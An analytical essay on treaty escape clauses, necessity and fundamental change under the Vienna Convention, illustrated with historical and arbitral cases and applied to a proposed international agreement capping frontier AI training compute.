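# Necessity and Fundamental-Change Escape Clauses in Treaties, and Their Abuse in Agreements on Frontier AI

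## The lawful ways out of a treaty, and what an AI agreement would restrict

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets a party stop performing an obligation, temporarily or permanently, under stated conditions. States have also claimed release where the text gave them none, pleading necessity, changed circumstances or survival. For example, a state might join a treaty that caps training compute, the total computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Its intelligence service then reports that a rival outside the treaty is preparing a far larger training run. The government announces that national survival now requires a run of the same size, and orders its engineers to begin. Other parties would find it hard to tell whether the report was accurate, and whether the government had wanted the larger run all along.

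No treaty of this kind is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a complete draft. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. How such an agreement should treat the government's claim depends on what the law of treaties already allows.

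### Why a treaty binds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the rules. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a reference page from the International Trade Centre, says the Convention codifies customary law. Customary law also binds states that never ratified the Convention, including the United States. Under Article 26, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot cite its own domestic law as a reason for not performing, so a parliament's vote to lift the cap does not change the country's international duty.

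Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state can end, leave or suspend a treaty only by applying the treaty's own terms or those of the Convention. The Convention's grounds include the consent of all parties, a material breach by another party, the permanent loss of something indispensable to performance, and a fundamental change of circumstances. The last applies only when an unforeseen change has removed the basis of consent and radically transformed the duties still owed. Survival is not a ground in itself, so a government that cites it has to rely on one of these grounds, an escape clause, or the separate plea of necessity, which excuses a breach when it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

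*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material constraints, and that they would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. If so, it matters whether an exit counts as lawful, because a state presumably loses less trust by leaving lawfully than by breaking its promise.

### Ending, leaving, suspending, and breaching with an excuse

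A treaty can end for all its parties. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had no fixed term, but in 1994, as Scher and colleagues recount, the Marrakesh agreement absorbed its rules and replaced its institutions with the World Trade Organization. Under Article 70, termination frees the parties from further performance but does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that performance had already created, so a party that owed a debt under the old treaty would still owe it.

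Withdrawal removes one party and leaves the treaty in force for the rest. North Korea's withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a prominent but contested case. Scher and colleagues treat it as accomplished, while Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. Accrued obligations survive here too, and under Article 43 the leaving state keeps every duty it owes under international law independently of the treaty. North Korea remained a member of the United Nations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on it after its 2006 nuclear test.

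When a treaty depends on two parties, withdrawal by either one comes close to terminating it. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. An AI agreement built around two leading powers would run the same risk.

Suspension halts obligations while the treaty continues to exist. Suppose an attack disables the network through which inspectors watch AI data centres, and all the parties agree to halt inspections for three months, as Article 57 permits. The inspection duties are suspended for that period, but the parties' other legal relations continue. Article 72 also requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the resumption of inspections. Scattering chips across hidden sites during the three months would very probably violate that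 requirement.

A treaty stays in force even when a state has an excuse for breaching it. Suppose a state exceeds the cap for a week to build a defence against a cyberattack that is shutting down its hospitals, and pleads necessity. Article 73 leaves questions of state responsibility outside the Convention, so a separate body of law, with its own test, governs the plea. The cap still binds the state, which must comply again once the excuse no longer applies.

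The government in the opening example has not said which of these it means. If it is withdrawing, it must follow the prescribed procedure and will be free of the cap afterwards. If it is pleading necessity, it may act at once but must resume compliance when the necessity ends. Neither route would free it from the cap both immediately and permanently.

If a state leaves the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, Article 60 treats that repudiation as a material breach. The other parties may then suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement. Where a breach by one party radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may also suspend the treaty for itself. A compute cap looks like a treaty of that type, because each party accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals do. One state's unlawful exit could therefore entitle every other party to suspend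 its own obligations under the cap.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, if the treaty provides for neither termination nor withdrawal, a party may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke cites the United Nations Charter as an agreement without termination conditions.

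An AI agreement with no withdrawal clause would most likely bind its parties legally to stay. The purpose of a compute cap weighs against implying a right to leave, because a single departure could defeat it. Practice in neighbouring fields is more ambiguous. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that they mainly regulate how an individual state may leave before the treaty's goal is met. The better reading seems to be that negotiators who know this and still omit a withdrawal clause have probably done so on purpose, though one could also argue from the same practice that states never mean to bind themselves permanently on security matters.

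Partial exit is no easier. Under Article 44, a state can exercise a right to withdraw or suspend only for the whole treaty, unless the parties agree otherwise. It therefore could not drop the training cap while keeping whatever access to chips the agreement gave it.

These doctrines matter only where a binding obligation exists. A state that has signed a political declaration has no treaty duty under it and needs no legal excuse for dropping it. This matters for AI because the first steps may well be non-binding. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a pledge not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Voluntary disclosures come next, and verified limits only later. A government that abandoned the early pledges would not violate Article 26 unless the parties had meant the text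 to bind them. Even a binding treaty would not bind AI companies directly, because they are not parties to it. The cap would reach a developer through its government's duty not to permit larger runs.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The draft is a proposal, and its drafters write that the political will to adopt it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, presents it as one example of a possible agreement. A sister version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a fifteen-member council and acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and that many of its numbers are guesses. The details below come from the version with a council led by the United States and China.

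The proposed agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the agreement would limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of a finished model, including every model that predates the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance reporting, disclosure of code and data, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted.

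The cap is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit.

Chip tracking would help enforce these thresholds. Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit with training time in mind. At an effective 990 trillion operations per second each, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. An undeclared cluster just under the limit would therefore need roughly a week to reach the monitored range at 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned range at 10^24. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what they are used for.

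Limits on hardware alone would not be enough, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. The parties would therefore ban or monitor research into stronger general-purpose training methods, decentralised training that could be done outside the monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, with a technical body beneath it. The technical body could authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities that its director-general deems safe, but each council member could veto them. The government in the opening example could therefore request an exception without leaving the treaty. Its request would fail if either council member objected, and a run for military survival is hard to present as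 safe. The government also could not plead that the run had a modest purpose, because under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence.

The council could also change the duties of states that have no seat on it without their consent, because amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them. Under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. States without a seat therefore have good reason to insist on a way out. The draft lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. It also permits force against superintelligence projects as a last resort.

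### Why leaving would be harder to manage than in most treaties

Technical change can alter what a cap means while its wording stays the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what 2.7 × 10^25 does at the start. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold on its own. The research limits exist to slow this process, but if some research gets past them, the treaty will soon be a different bargain from the one the parties signed, and any of them could present that as a reason to withdraw.

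Violations are also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents and around 10^21 FLOP, an amount the paper calls "effectively undetectable". Both figures are below the draft's thresholds for chips and training, so only the research ban would cover such work. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

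This uncertainty weakens the exit process in two ways. A party that can cheat undetected has little reason to announce a withdrawal. A party that sincerely fears a rival's secret project may have no proof of it, so its reason for leaving will look much like a pretext.

A state may also gain an advantage by leaving first. In most trade disputes, the injured states can respond to a defection with measures of their own and restore the balance later, but that may not work here. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to automate AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A head start of one notice period could then be decisive. The banned run need not take long. By the arithmetic above, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, and would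 finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months if its chips maintained the same efficiency.

Experts disagree about whether a state would gain by defecting. Scher and colleagues call the incentive illusory, because they think nobody could control the superintelligence that the race would produce. A government that rejects this view will act on its own estimate, and it can prepare to leave while still a member in good standing. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry under the agreement's protection, and then withdraws, so their draft would let the council limit annual chip production.

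## How self-preservation was used to break treaties

A government that broke a cap on AI training in the name of national survival would be using an old argument. Until well into the twentieth century, many lawyers accepted a doctrine of self-preservation, under which a state's right to survive overrides its treaty duties. Governments used this doctrine, along with the looser claim that circumstances had changed, to get out of treaties they no longer wanted. Later drafters had this history in mind when they wrote the rules that a government breaking a training cap would have to rely on today.

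### The doctrine and its critics

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, gave the classic statement of the self-preservation argument in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He reasoned that a nation has a duty to preserve itself, and that its duties to itself come before its duties to others. He concluded that if the help promised in a treaty of assistance conflicted with a nation's duties to itself, the case was "tacitly and necessarily excepted in the treaty" (translation quoted in Manton, *Necessity in International Law*, 2016).

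Vattel set limits on what a state in trouble could do. A starving nation could seize a neighbour's grain only if it had no other way to feed itself and the neighbour was not equally short, and it had to pay if it could. He was equally wary of appeals to changed circumstances. *The Doctrine “rebus sic stantibus” in International Treaties* (Paul, 1970) reports that he thought it shameful to treat any change as a reason for withdrawal, because no promise would then bind anyone. A change was a valid reason only if it altered the circumstances on which the promise was based.

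In 1832 Herbert Jenner, Britain's Advocate General, applied Vattel's exception against British interests. Portugal had seized some British property that it had a treaty duty to protect, and used it to supply troops putting down a rebellion. Jenner cited Vattel and advised his government that Portugal could do this if the need was imminent and urgent and the goods were indispensable to the state's safety. He treated necessity as a claim that an outsider could check against the facts.

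By the end of the century, many writers ranked self-preservation first among the "fundamental rights" of states, and some paid less attention to its limits. W. E. Hall, an English lawyer whose treatise remained in print for decades, held that almost all of a state's duties give way to self-preservation in the last resort. He compared the state to a person who may protect himself when the law fails to protect him. John Westlake, professor of international law at Cambridge, rejected the idea of fundamental rights because it let a state injure a neighbour that had done nothing wrong. He would have kept only a right of self-defence.

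In a 1911 book, the German jurist Erich Kaufmann went further than Hall. He denied that the doctrine of changed circumstances could be carried over from private contracts to treaties, because a contract belongs to a legal order above both parties, while states deal with each other as equals under no higher order. *動態的国際法秩序への解釈論的視座 (2)* (西, 2015) examines this distinction. Kaufmann concluded that a treaty binds a state only while it fits the state's vital interests, and that a state could end a treaty if performing it would mean sacrificing its self-preservation or vital development. When two states' vital claims collided, he thought war was the proper way to find out which had more ethical and physical strength behind it.

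Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, describes two objections that the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht raised to Kaufmann's theory in 1933. The first was that the theory made treaties bind states less firmly than contracts bind individuals, merely because the parties were states. The second was that it fit the history poorly, since on the rare occasions when governments had broken treaties citing changed circumstances, their survival had obviously not been at stake. Kulaga adds that a test of survival is in principle very strict, but becomes dangerous when each state decides for itself whether it has met the test. That seems right, and the cases below support it.

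### Four treaties

**The Black Sea, 1870.** After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 neutralised the Black Sea and limited the warships that Russia and Turkey could keep there. Under Article 14, the parties could change these limits only by unanimous agreement. France, one of the victors of 1856, was losing a war against Prussia in October 1870 when the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, notified the other parties that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the limits. He cited several breaches of the treaty, new warship equipment, and the union of the Danubian Principalities (the future Romania), which the other powers had accepted.

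The other parties protested, and Germany proposed a conference, which met in London in 1871. At its first session Russia joined Germany, Britain, Austria, Italy and Turkey in declaring it a basic principle of international law that no power may free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of all the parties. In March the conference replaced the Black Sea articles, and Russia regained the right to keep a fleet there.

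It is hard to say which of these two acts counts as the precedent. Georg Schwarzenberger, whom Paul cites, reconciled them by arguing that the powers accepted changed circumstances as a ground for ending a treaty but denied that one party could decide this alone. On that reading, Russia had a case but pursued it in the wrong way, and the conference corrected the error. This is legally coherent, but it created a poor incentive, because Russia announced its release first, obtained the revision afterwards, and in return signed a statement of principle. In 1886 Russia declared that it would no longer recognise the free port of Batum, which the 1878 Treaty of Berlin had established, and Britain protested again.

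Weaker parties had made similar concessions long before. When Elizabeth I of England claimed that changed circumstances had released her from obligations to the Netherlands, the Dutch rejected the argument as bad law but released her anyway, "being afraid to anger so mighty a princess". Still, the London Declaration of 1871 gave later governments a text to cite. When Germany repudiated the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles in 1935, the Council of the League of Nations condemned it in almost the same words as the declaration, but Germany continued to rearm.

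**Bosnia, 1908.** The Treaty of Berlin had also put the Ottoman provinces of Bosnia and Herzegovina under Austro-Hungarian control without transferring sovereignty. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary notified the other parties that it felt compelled to change this article and annex the provinces, citing political changes in the Balkans and the Young Turk revolution in the Ottoman Empire. H. H. Asquith, the British prime minister, replied that no state could alter a treaty without the other parties' consent, and that public confidence would collapse if states made a custom of doing so. After long negotiations the other states recognised the annexation.

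**Belgium, 1914.** An 1839 treaty bound Germany to respect Belgian neutrality. When Germany invaded in August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that the invasion violated international law, but that Germany was under threat and "necessity knows no law". He later dismissed the treaty as a "scrap of paper". Britain, another guarantor of Belgian neutrality, entered the war, and Germany occupied most of Belgium for the next four years. In January 1916 the American Institute of International Law adopted a declaration that answered the German argument. According to Alvarez (1919), in *The State's Right of Self-Preservation*, the declaration affirmed every nation's right to exist but denied that this right justified unlawful acts against innocent states.

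Manton argues that such episodes tell us little about necessity as a legal doctrine. Before 1945 the law placed few limits on going to war, so a government that called its invasion necessary was looking for political approval. Where a treaty did forbid the invasion, making a plea that nobody else could review meant denying the law altogether. The argument fits Bethmann Hollweg well, because he admitted the breach and offered no legal excuse for it. It fits Gorchakov less well, because he cited legal grounds, namely breaches by others and specific changes since 1856, and the powers answered him with a legal principle. Treaty drafters therefore cannot assume that a state acting in bad faith will avoid legal language.

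**Load lines, 1941.** The International Load Line Convention of 1930 limited how heavily owners could load merchant ships. The United States suspended it in 1941, some months before entering the Second World War. The Attorney General advised that a treaty stops being binding when the basic conditions on which it rested have essentially changed. The parties had written the convention for peacetime shipping, and war had transformed that trade. Paul mentions no protest, and stresses that the convention was commercial and that the United States suspended it without terminating it.

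### Signs of a pretext

Four features of these cases might help an outsider tell a pretext from a real emergency: the state had not first asked to renegotiate, it had created the peril itself, it did more than the peril required, and it did not offer to resume performance. The load-line case is a useful check on each, because a feature that also appears there cannot by itself prove bad faith.

Russia and Austria-Hungary both announced a decision and negotiated afterwards, although a treaty clause required Russia to get unanimous agreement. Germany gave Belgium an ultimatum demanding passage for its army rather than asking for new terms. In 1926, by contrast, China first asked Belgium to revise their treaty of 1865, citing sixty years of political and commercial change. Belgium answered that it would consider this when the political situation in China allowed. China then declared that the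 treaty would lapse that October. Belgium took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, but the two governments settled it by negotiating a new treaty. China's request did not prevent a unilateral step, but it put the grievance on record and gave Belgium a chance to respond.

Paul's account of the load-line case mentions no prior request by the United States. If there was none, a government with a plausible reason acted without asking first, as Russia had. Much of Europe was at war or under occupation by then, so a conference of the parties would have been hard to hold. Failure to ask first is therefore strong evidence only where the state had time to ask and someone to ask. Russia had both in 1870, as the conference a few months later showed.

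The German case is the only one of the four in which the state clearly caused the peril it cited. Germany had declared war on Russia and France before it invaded Belgium, and the danger it cited came largely from those decisions. The United States had not started the war that disrupted shipping in 1941, so this sign distinguishes the two cases. The sign is absent from the other two cases, because Russia had not caused the advances in warship design and Austria-Hungary had not caused the Young Turk revolution. Their claims were weak because they faced little peril. An investigator who asks only who caused the danger could miss this, and should first ask for evidence that the danger existed.

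Action beyond what the peril required is easier to identify. If new warships had made the limits of 1856 obsolete, Russia could have asked for higher limits, but it rejected the limits entirely. Austria-Hungary already controlled Bosnia, and a revolution in Constantinople might have justified firmer guarantees of that control, but Austria-Hungary took permanent sovereignty. By contrast, the United States suspended one technical convention that dealt directly with the activity the war had disrupted. Even so, the Attorney General justified the suspension with a much broader principle, which implied that the treaty had ceased to bind and so left nothing to suspend. A government can act more moderately than its legal theory would allow, and its actions are better evidence of what it wants.

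Neither Russia nor Austria-Hungary offered to return to the old terms, since each wanted a permanent change. The United States chose suspension, which implied that it would return. Bethmann Hollweg's case is harder to classify, because in the same speech he promised to make good the wrong done to Belgium once Germany had achieved its military aims. Such an offer commits the state to little, because the state itself decides when it falls due. An offer to resume should count in a state's favour only if it names a date or an event that other parties can verify.

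The load-line case is an imperfect control because overloaded ships mainly endangered their own crews and undercut competitors, and nobody's national security depended on the rule. The other parties had less reason to object than the powers did in 1870, so the lack of a recorded protest does not prove that they accepted the American argument. A training cap is more like the Black Sea clauses. Both limit a source of military power, and a party that escapes the limit weakens those that still observe it. Other governments would probably contest even an honest claim, so their silence would be stronger evidence of acceptance than it was in 1941.

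If the government in the earlier example really has learned of a rival's huge training run outside the treaty, it could ask the treaty's council for an exception and share what evidence it can. It could also limit its own run to the size of the rival's, keep the inspectors at the site, and promise to stop when they confirm that the rival has stopped. A government that wanted the larger run all along would have reason to avoid these steps, because they would limit what it could gain. A government that skips them may still be sincere, particularly if disclosure would expose an intelligence source, but it should have to explain why each step was impossible.

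### From a right to a prohibition

By the middle of the twentieth century, the doctrine of self-preservation had lost most of its defenders. At the Nuremberg trials, German defendants argued that the invasion of Denmark and Norway had been necessary and that Germany's own judgement of that necessity was conclusive. The tribunal rejected this argument, holding that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication if anyone is to enforce international law.

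In the 1960s, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the modern rules, kept a remedy for changed circumstances. It reasoned that a state trapped in an unduly burdensome treaty with no lawful remedy might simply act outside the law. But it dropped the name *rebus sic stantibus* because of its doctrinal associations, and it made the rule objective rather than dependent on a state's view of its own interests. Kulaga reads this as a rejection of Kaufmann's theory, meaning that danger to interests that a state itself defines as vital does not amount to a fundamental change.

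The Commission also reversed Vattel's starting point, which was that the exception was part of the treaty from the beginning and a state in distress had only to point to it. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not invoke a fundamental change of circumstances unless it meets the listed conditions. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that this "negative and conditional wording" confines the plea to exceptional cases. Under Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state likewise may not invoke necessity "unless" its act satisfies the test (Sloane reproduces the article in full in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*). A state that breaks a treaty must therefore establish its excuse; the other parties do not have to disprove it.

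Some details of these rules address particular abuses. In its commentary on necessity, the Commission cites the invasion of Belgium as the classic case of misuse and explains that the strict limits are meant to prevent a repeat. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, or rely on Article 62 if its own breach caused the change in circumstances. A plea of necessity also lapses when the emergency ends, so it could not have justified a permanent annexation like that of 1908.

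Sloane doubts that the modern rule is as narrow as its phrasing suggests. The early authorities he examines confined necessity to threats to a state's security, whereas Article 25 protects any "essential interest", a phrase that governments may try to interpret broadly. He accepts that the article also requires states to consider the essential interests of others, a requirement he does not find in the early writers. He overstates that contrast a little, because Vattel did refuse relief at the expense of a neighbour in equal need. His main point stands, because a government that exceeded a cap on training runs could now plead necessity for something well short of national survival, such as the defence of its banking system. It would still have to show that its training run did not seriously impair the essential interests of the states observing the cap.

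## Testing a plea of necessity

A state that pleads necessity must meet every condition in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility. Its act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the state contributed to the emergency or if the obligation itself rules out necessity.

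The fullest guide to these conditions is the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, and as Sloane points out, the UN General Assembly only commended them to governments. Courts still treat Article 25 as customary law, largely because of a dispute over dams on the Danube.

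### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. A power plant at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, would release water twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked. A second dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the surges downstream. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, abandoned it that October, and declared the whole treaty terminated in 1992. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity" before the International Court of Justice, arguing that groundwater levels would fall, that river plants and animals would die out, and that the wells supplying two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less and dirtier water. The Court rejected the plea in 1997.

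The Court accepted that protecting the region's environment was an essential interest of Hungary, and agreed with the Commission that such an interest need not concern the state's existence. The Commission declines to list essential interests in advance, so this condition probably excludes few claims that a government would make.

The plea failed because Hungary had not established a peril. Hungary had described the ecological effects as uncertain and had asked for more studies. In June 1989, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after completion of the Gabčíkovo works. The Court held that uncertainty, however serious, could not establish that a peril existed, so it could reject the plea without deciding whose scientists were right.

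The Court added that harm far in the future may count as imminent once a state establishes that it is certain and inevitable. The Commission is a little more generous to states acting under scientific doubt, and asks whether the "evidence reasonably available at the time" clearly established the peril. Under these two statements, a state seems to need more certainty the further off the harm is.

Hungary had other ways to protect itself. It could have tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to counter riverbed erosion, or treated river water for Budapest. The Court did not think it mattered that these measures would have cost more, and the Commission likewise rules out the plea when a lawful alternative exists, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. Hungary was also still negotiating with Czechoslovakia over the project and its deadlines. The Commission counts such cooperation,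 including action through an international organisation, among the available "ways".

Britain came closer to meeting the condition in 1967, when the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. The government waited until other remedies had failed before bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Britain offered no legal argument and no court ruled, so the episode is better evidence that governments will tolerate such action than that Article 25 permits it.

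The Court also held that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. Hungary had joined the project after extensive studies, asked for slower work in 1983 and faster work in 1989, and suspended work three months after the second request. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Indecision about a timetable does not damage a river, and if joining a project that later looks harmful counts as contribution, few treaty parties could plead necessity. The Commission's test is easier to defend because it disregards incidental or peripheral contributions.

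Since the plea had already failed, the Court did not ask whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The Commission reads that condition as requiring a reasonable assessment of all the competing interests, so the acting state's own view of them is not decisive.

An obligation can also exclude the plea, expressly or by implication. The laws of war are the standard example. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes those laws, reasons that states made them for emergencies, so an emergency cannot excuse a breach unless a particular rule allows it. Article 26 also rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression.

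### After a successful plea

The Court held that even if Hungary's plea of necessity had succeeded, the 1977 treaty would have remained in force, and the duty to perform it would have resumed as soon as the necessity ended. Article 27 contains the same rule and adds that a state must resume performance to the extent that conditions allow, so a partial recovery restores part of the duty.

Russia's conduct in 1893 is an example of a temporary measure. Unrestricted hunting on the high seas threatened to wipe out a fur seal population. Just before the hunting season opened, Russia banned sealing in part of those waters, described the ban as provisional, and offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement with Britain.

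Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must pay for material loss that its act caused. Hungary conceded that it would owe its partner compensation even if its plea succeeded. The Commission reasoned that a state could otherwise make an innocent neighbour bear the loss from protecting the state's own interests. It offers no formula and expects the states concerned to agree on whether compensation is due and how much.

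### Five awards on one crisis

Financial trouble can amount to necessity in principle, but an early tribunal required something close to ruin. The Ottoman Empire blamed its finances for late payment of a debt to Russia, and in 1912 the arbitrators found that paying some six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. The empire's case was much weaker than the one Argentina had ninety years later.

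Argentina had privatised its gas industry in the early 1990s on terms that appealed to foreign investors. *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the terms the American company CMS expected when it bought nearly 30 per cent of a gas transporter. The transporter would calculate its tariffs in dollars and adjust them every six months in line with American producer prices. A serious economic crisis began in the late 1990s and deepened in 2001. In January 2002 an emergency law ended both rights and converted the tariffs at one peso to the dollar, and the peso soon lost most of its value.

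CMS and other American investors brought claims under the US-Argentina investment treaty at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. Argentina raised two separate defences. The first was the general plea of necessity in Article 25, and the second was the treaty's own emergency clause, Article XI, under which the treaty "shall not preclude" measures necessary to maintain public order or protect a party's essential security interests. Four of the claimants had invested in gas, while Continental Casualty owned an Argentine insurer.

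| Case | Emergency defence | Damages | Annulment proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Rejected | $133.2 million | 2007: committee criticised the reasoning on necessity but left the result in place |
| LG&E (2006) | Accepted for about 17 months | $57.4 million, for losses outside that period | No decision |
| Enron (2007) | Rejected | $106.2 million | 2010: committee annulled the findings on necessity and the damages |
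| Sempra (2007) | Rejected | $128.3 million | 2010: committee annulled the whole award |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Accepted for nearly all the claims | $2.8 million | 2011: committee upheld the award |

The CMS tribunal accepted that the crisis might have put an essential interest in grave and imminent peril. It rejected the Article 25 plea because it was not persuaded that the emergency measures were the only means available, and because it traced the crisis partly to Argentine policy in the 1980s and 1990s. The Enron and Sempra tribunals reasoned similarly. Francisco Orrego Vicuña, a Chilean jurist, presided over all three tribunals.

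The LG&E tribunal looked at the same crisis under the same treaty and found a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003. It thought Argentina had needed a broad economic package, even if the government could have drafted it differently. It also held that the investors had not proved that Argentina caused the crisis, although under Article 25 one would expect the state to prove its own excuse. Of the three arbitrators, Francisco Rezek also joined the CMS award and Albert Jan van den Berg the Enron award, both of which rejected the defence.

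Much of the disagreement is about what "only way" means. If it means that no other policy was conceivable, no government can meet the test in a financial crisis, because some economist will always have proposed a different plan. The committee that reviewed the Enron award in 2010 objected that the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that alternatives existed without first deciding what the phrase means in law. For example, the tribunal had not decided whether an alternative counts if it would have been much less effective. The Commission's commentary partly resolves the problem by counting only lawful alternatives, but it gives no guidance on how effective they must be.

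The tribunals also disagreed about how Article XI relates to Article 25. The CMS tribunal held in effect that Argentina could not use the treaty's clause without also meeting the customary conditions. The annulment committee in that case found that the tribunal had made manifest errors of law by equating the two defences and by failing to examine Article XI's own conditions. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal, but an annulment committee cannot correct errors and can set an award aside only for a few grave defects.

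A measure that falls within Article XI does not breach the treaty, and Article 25 matters only once there is a breach to excuse. The text of Article XI also does not require the state to be blameless for the crisis, and its word "necessary" is looser than Article 25's "only". In 2010 the committee in Sempra treated a similar confusion of the two defences as a failure to apply the treaty's clause at all, and annulled the award. Argentina therefore remained liable to CMS for $133.2 million but was freed from an award of $128.3 million to Sempra, although the legal mistake was much the same in both cases.

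In Continental Casualty, the arbitrators interpreted Article XI on its own terms and borrowed a test from trade law to decide whether a less harmful alternative had been reasonably available. Argentina met this test on almost every point. The arbitrators awarded damages only for treasury bills that Argentina restructured in 2004, when the worst of the crisis was over.

The CMS tribunal also considered what would have followed if the plea had succeeded. Witnesses had testified that the crisis was subsiding by the end of 2002, so Argentina's duty to comply would have revived. The tribunal would still have ordered compensation, because it saw no reason why the investor should bear the entire cost of protecting Argentina's interests. The LG&E tribunal disagreed and left the investors to bear their losses from the emergency period.

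Argentina thus did well where the tribunal gave real weight to the treaty's own clause and badly where it insisted on the conditions of Article 25. States that write an emergency clause into a treaty on AI training could avoid some of this inconsistency by stating whether the clause replaces the general plea or applies alongside it, and who pays for losses in the meantime.

### One rule for every obligation

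Sloane doubts that international law needs a general plea of necessity, and he questions how it came to be accepted as law. When the International Court of Justice declared in 1997 that necessity was part of customary law, it cited the Commission's draft without examining how states had behaved. Four years later the Commission in turn cited the Court in support of Article 25, and in 2004 the Court applied the article again without further analysis.

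His larger objection is that one formula has to cover obligations that have little in common. He accepts necessity within a particular field where the rule has a clear purpose and effective institutions control it, such as trade law. Human rights treaties that permit derogation in a public emergency may be another example. National legal systems can allow a general defence because legislatures and courts keep it in check, but international law has no reliable equivalent. Sloane also worries that a state will get "two bites at the apple", first under the treaty's own emergency rule and then under Article 25, as with Argentina's two defences. He would prefer tribunals to weigh the competing interests openly, guided by human welfare rather than the survival of the state.

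Manton defends the plea as a safety valve. He argues that obligations must bind, but that the law must sometimes allow exceptions if it is to survive, because requiring a state to comply whatever the consequences can do more harm than a breach would. In his view, customary international law provides a sound basis for the plea and also limits it, and the fear that states will abuse the plea is unfounded.

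The cases give some support to Manton's confidence. Hungary's environmental worries were sincere enough for it to stop a major project, and Argentina's crisis was undoubtedly real, yet most of the tribunals refused to excuse the two states under Article 25. A plea that fails on such facts is not an easy way to escape a treaty. But the awards also bear out Sloane's point about institutions, since the result depended heavily on who sat on the tribunal and which text they began with.

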